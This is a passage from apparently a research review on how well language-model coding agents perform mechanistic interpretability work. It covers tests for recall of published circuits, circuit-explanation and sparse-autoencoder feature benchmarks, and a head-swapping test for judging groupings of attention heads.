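*AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tests for recall by giving agents anonymised materials and asking them to name the source paper. They rarely could, which makes direct recall unlikely but does not rule out partial memory. In interpretability, the prompts may reveal the paper even when the materials are anonymised. A simple alternative is to renumber the attention heads within each layer before the agent starts, which does not change what the model does. An agent that recited the published circuit would then name the wrong heads.

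In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested language model agents on 84 small transformers trained to follow known programs. They left out the name task because agents might remember it. The best agent chose the right one of five broad roles for 79% of components, while always choosing the most common role would have been right for 44%. The agent's written descriptions were less accurate. The stronger models usually proposed sensible hypotheses but often failed to test them properly, because their plans were incomplete or their code did not run.

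Agents have similar trouble with features. In *SAEScientist-Bench*, Tan, He and colleagues (2026) asked ten agents to find the sparse autoencoder feature that best represents a given concept. The agents' best score for choosing a feature that responds to the concept but not to similar texts was 93 out of 100, close to the 99 for features chosen by experts. Their best score for steering the model towards the concept was 31, compared with 58 for the experts' features.

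Haklay and colleagues also propose a test that doesn't require a published answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their QK or OV matrices should barely change the model's output. They used the size of the change to judge whether an agent had grouped similar heads together. On a scale from −1 to 1, the published groups for the name task scored 0.21 and random groups scored −0.28. The test can reveal a bad grouping, but not whether the agent correctly described what the heads in a group do.
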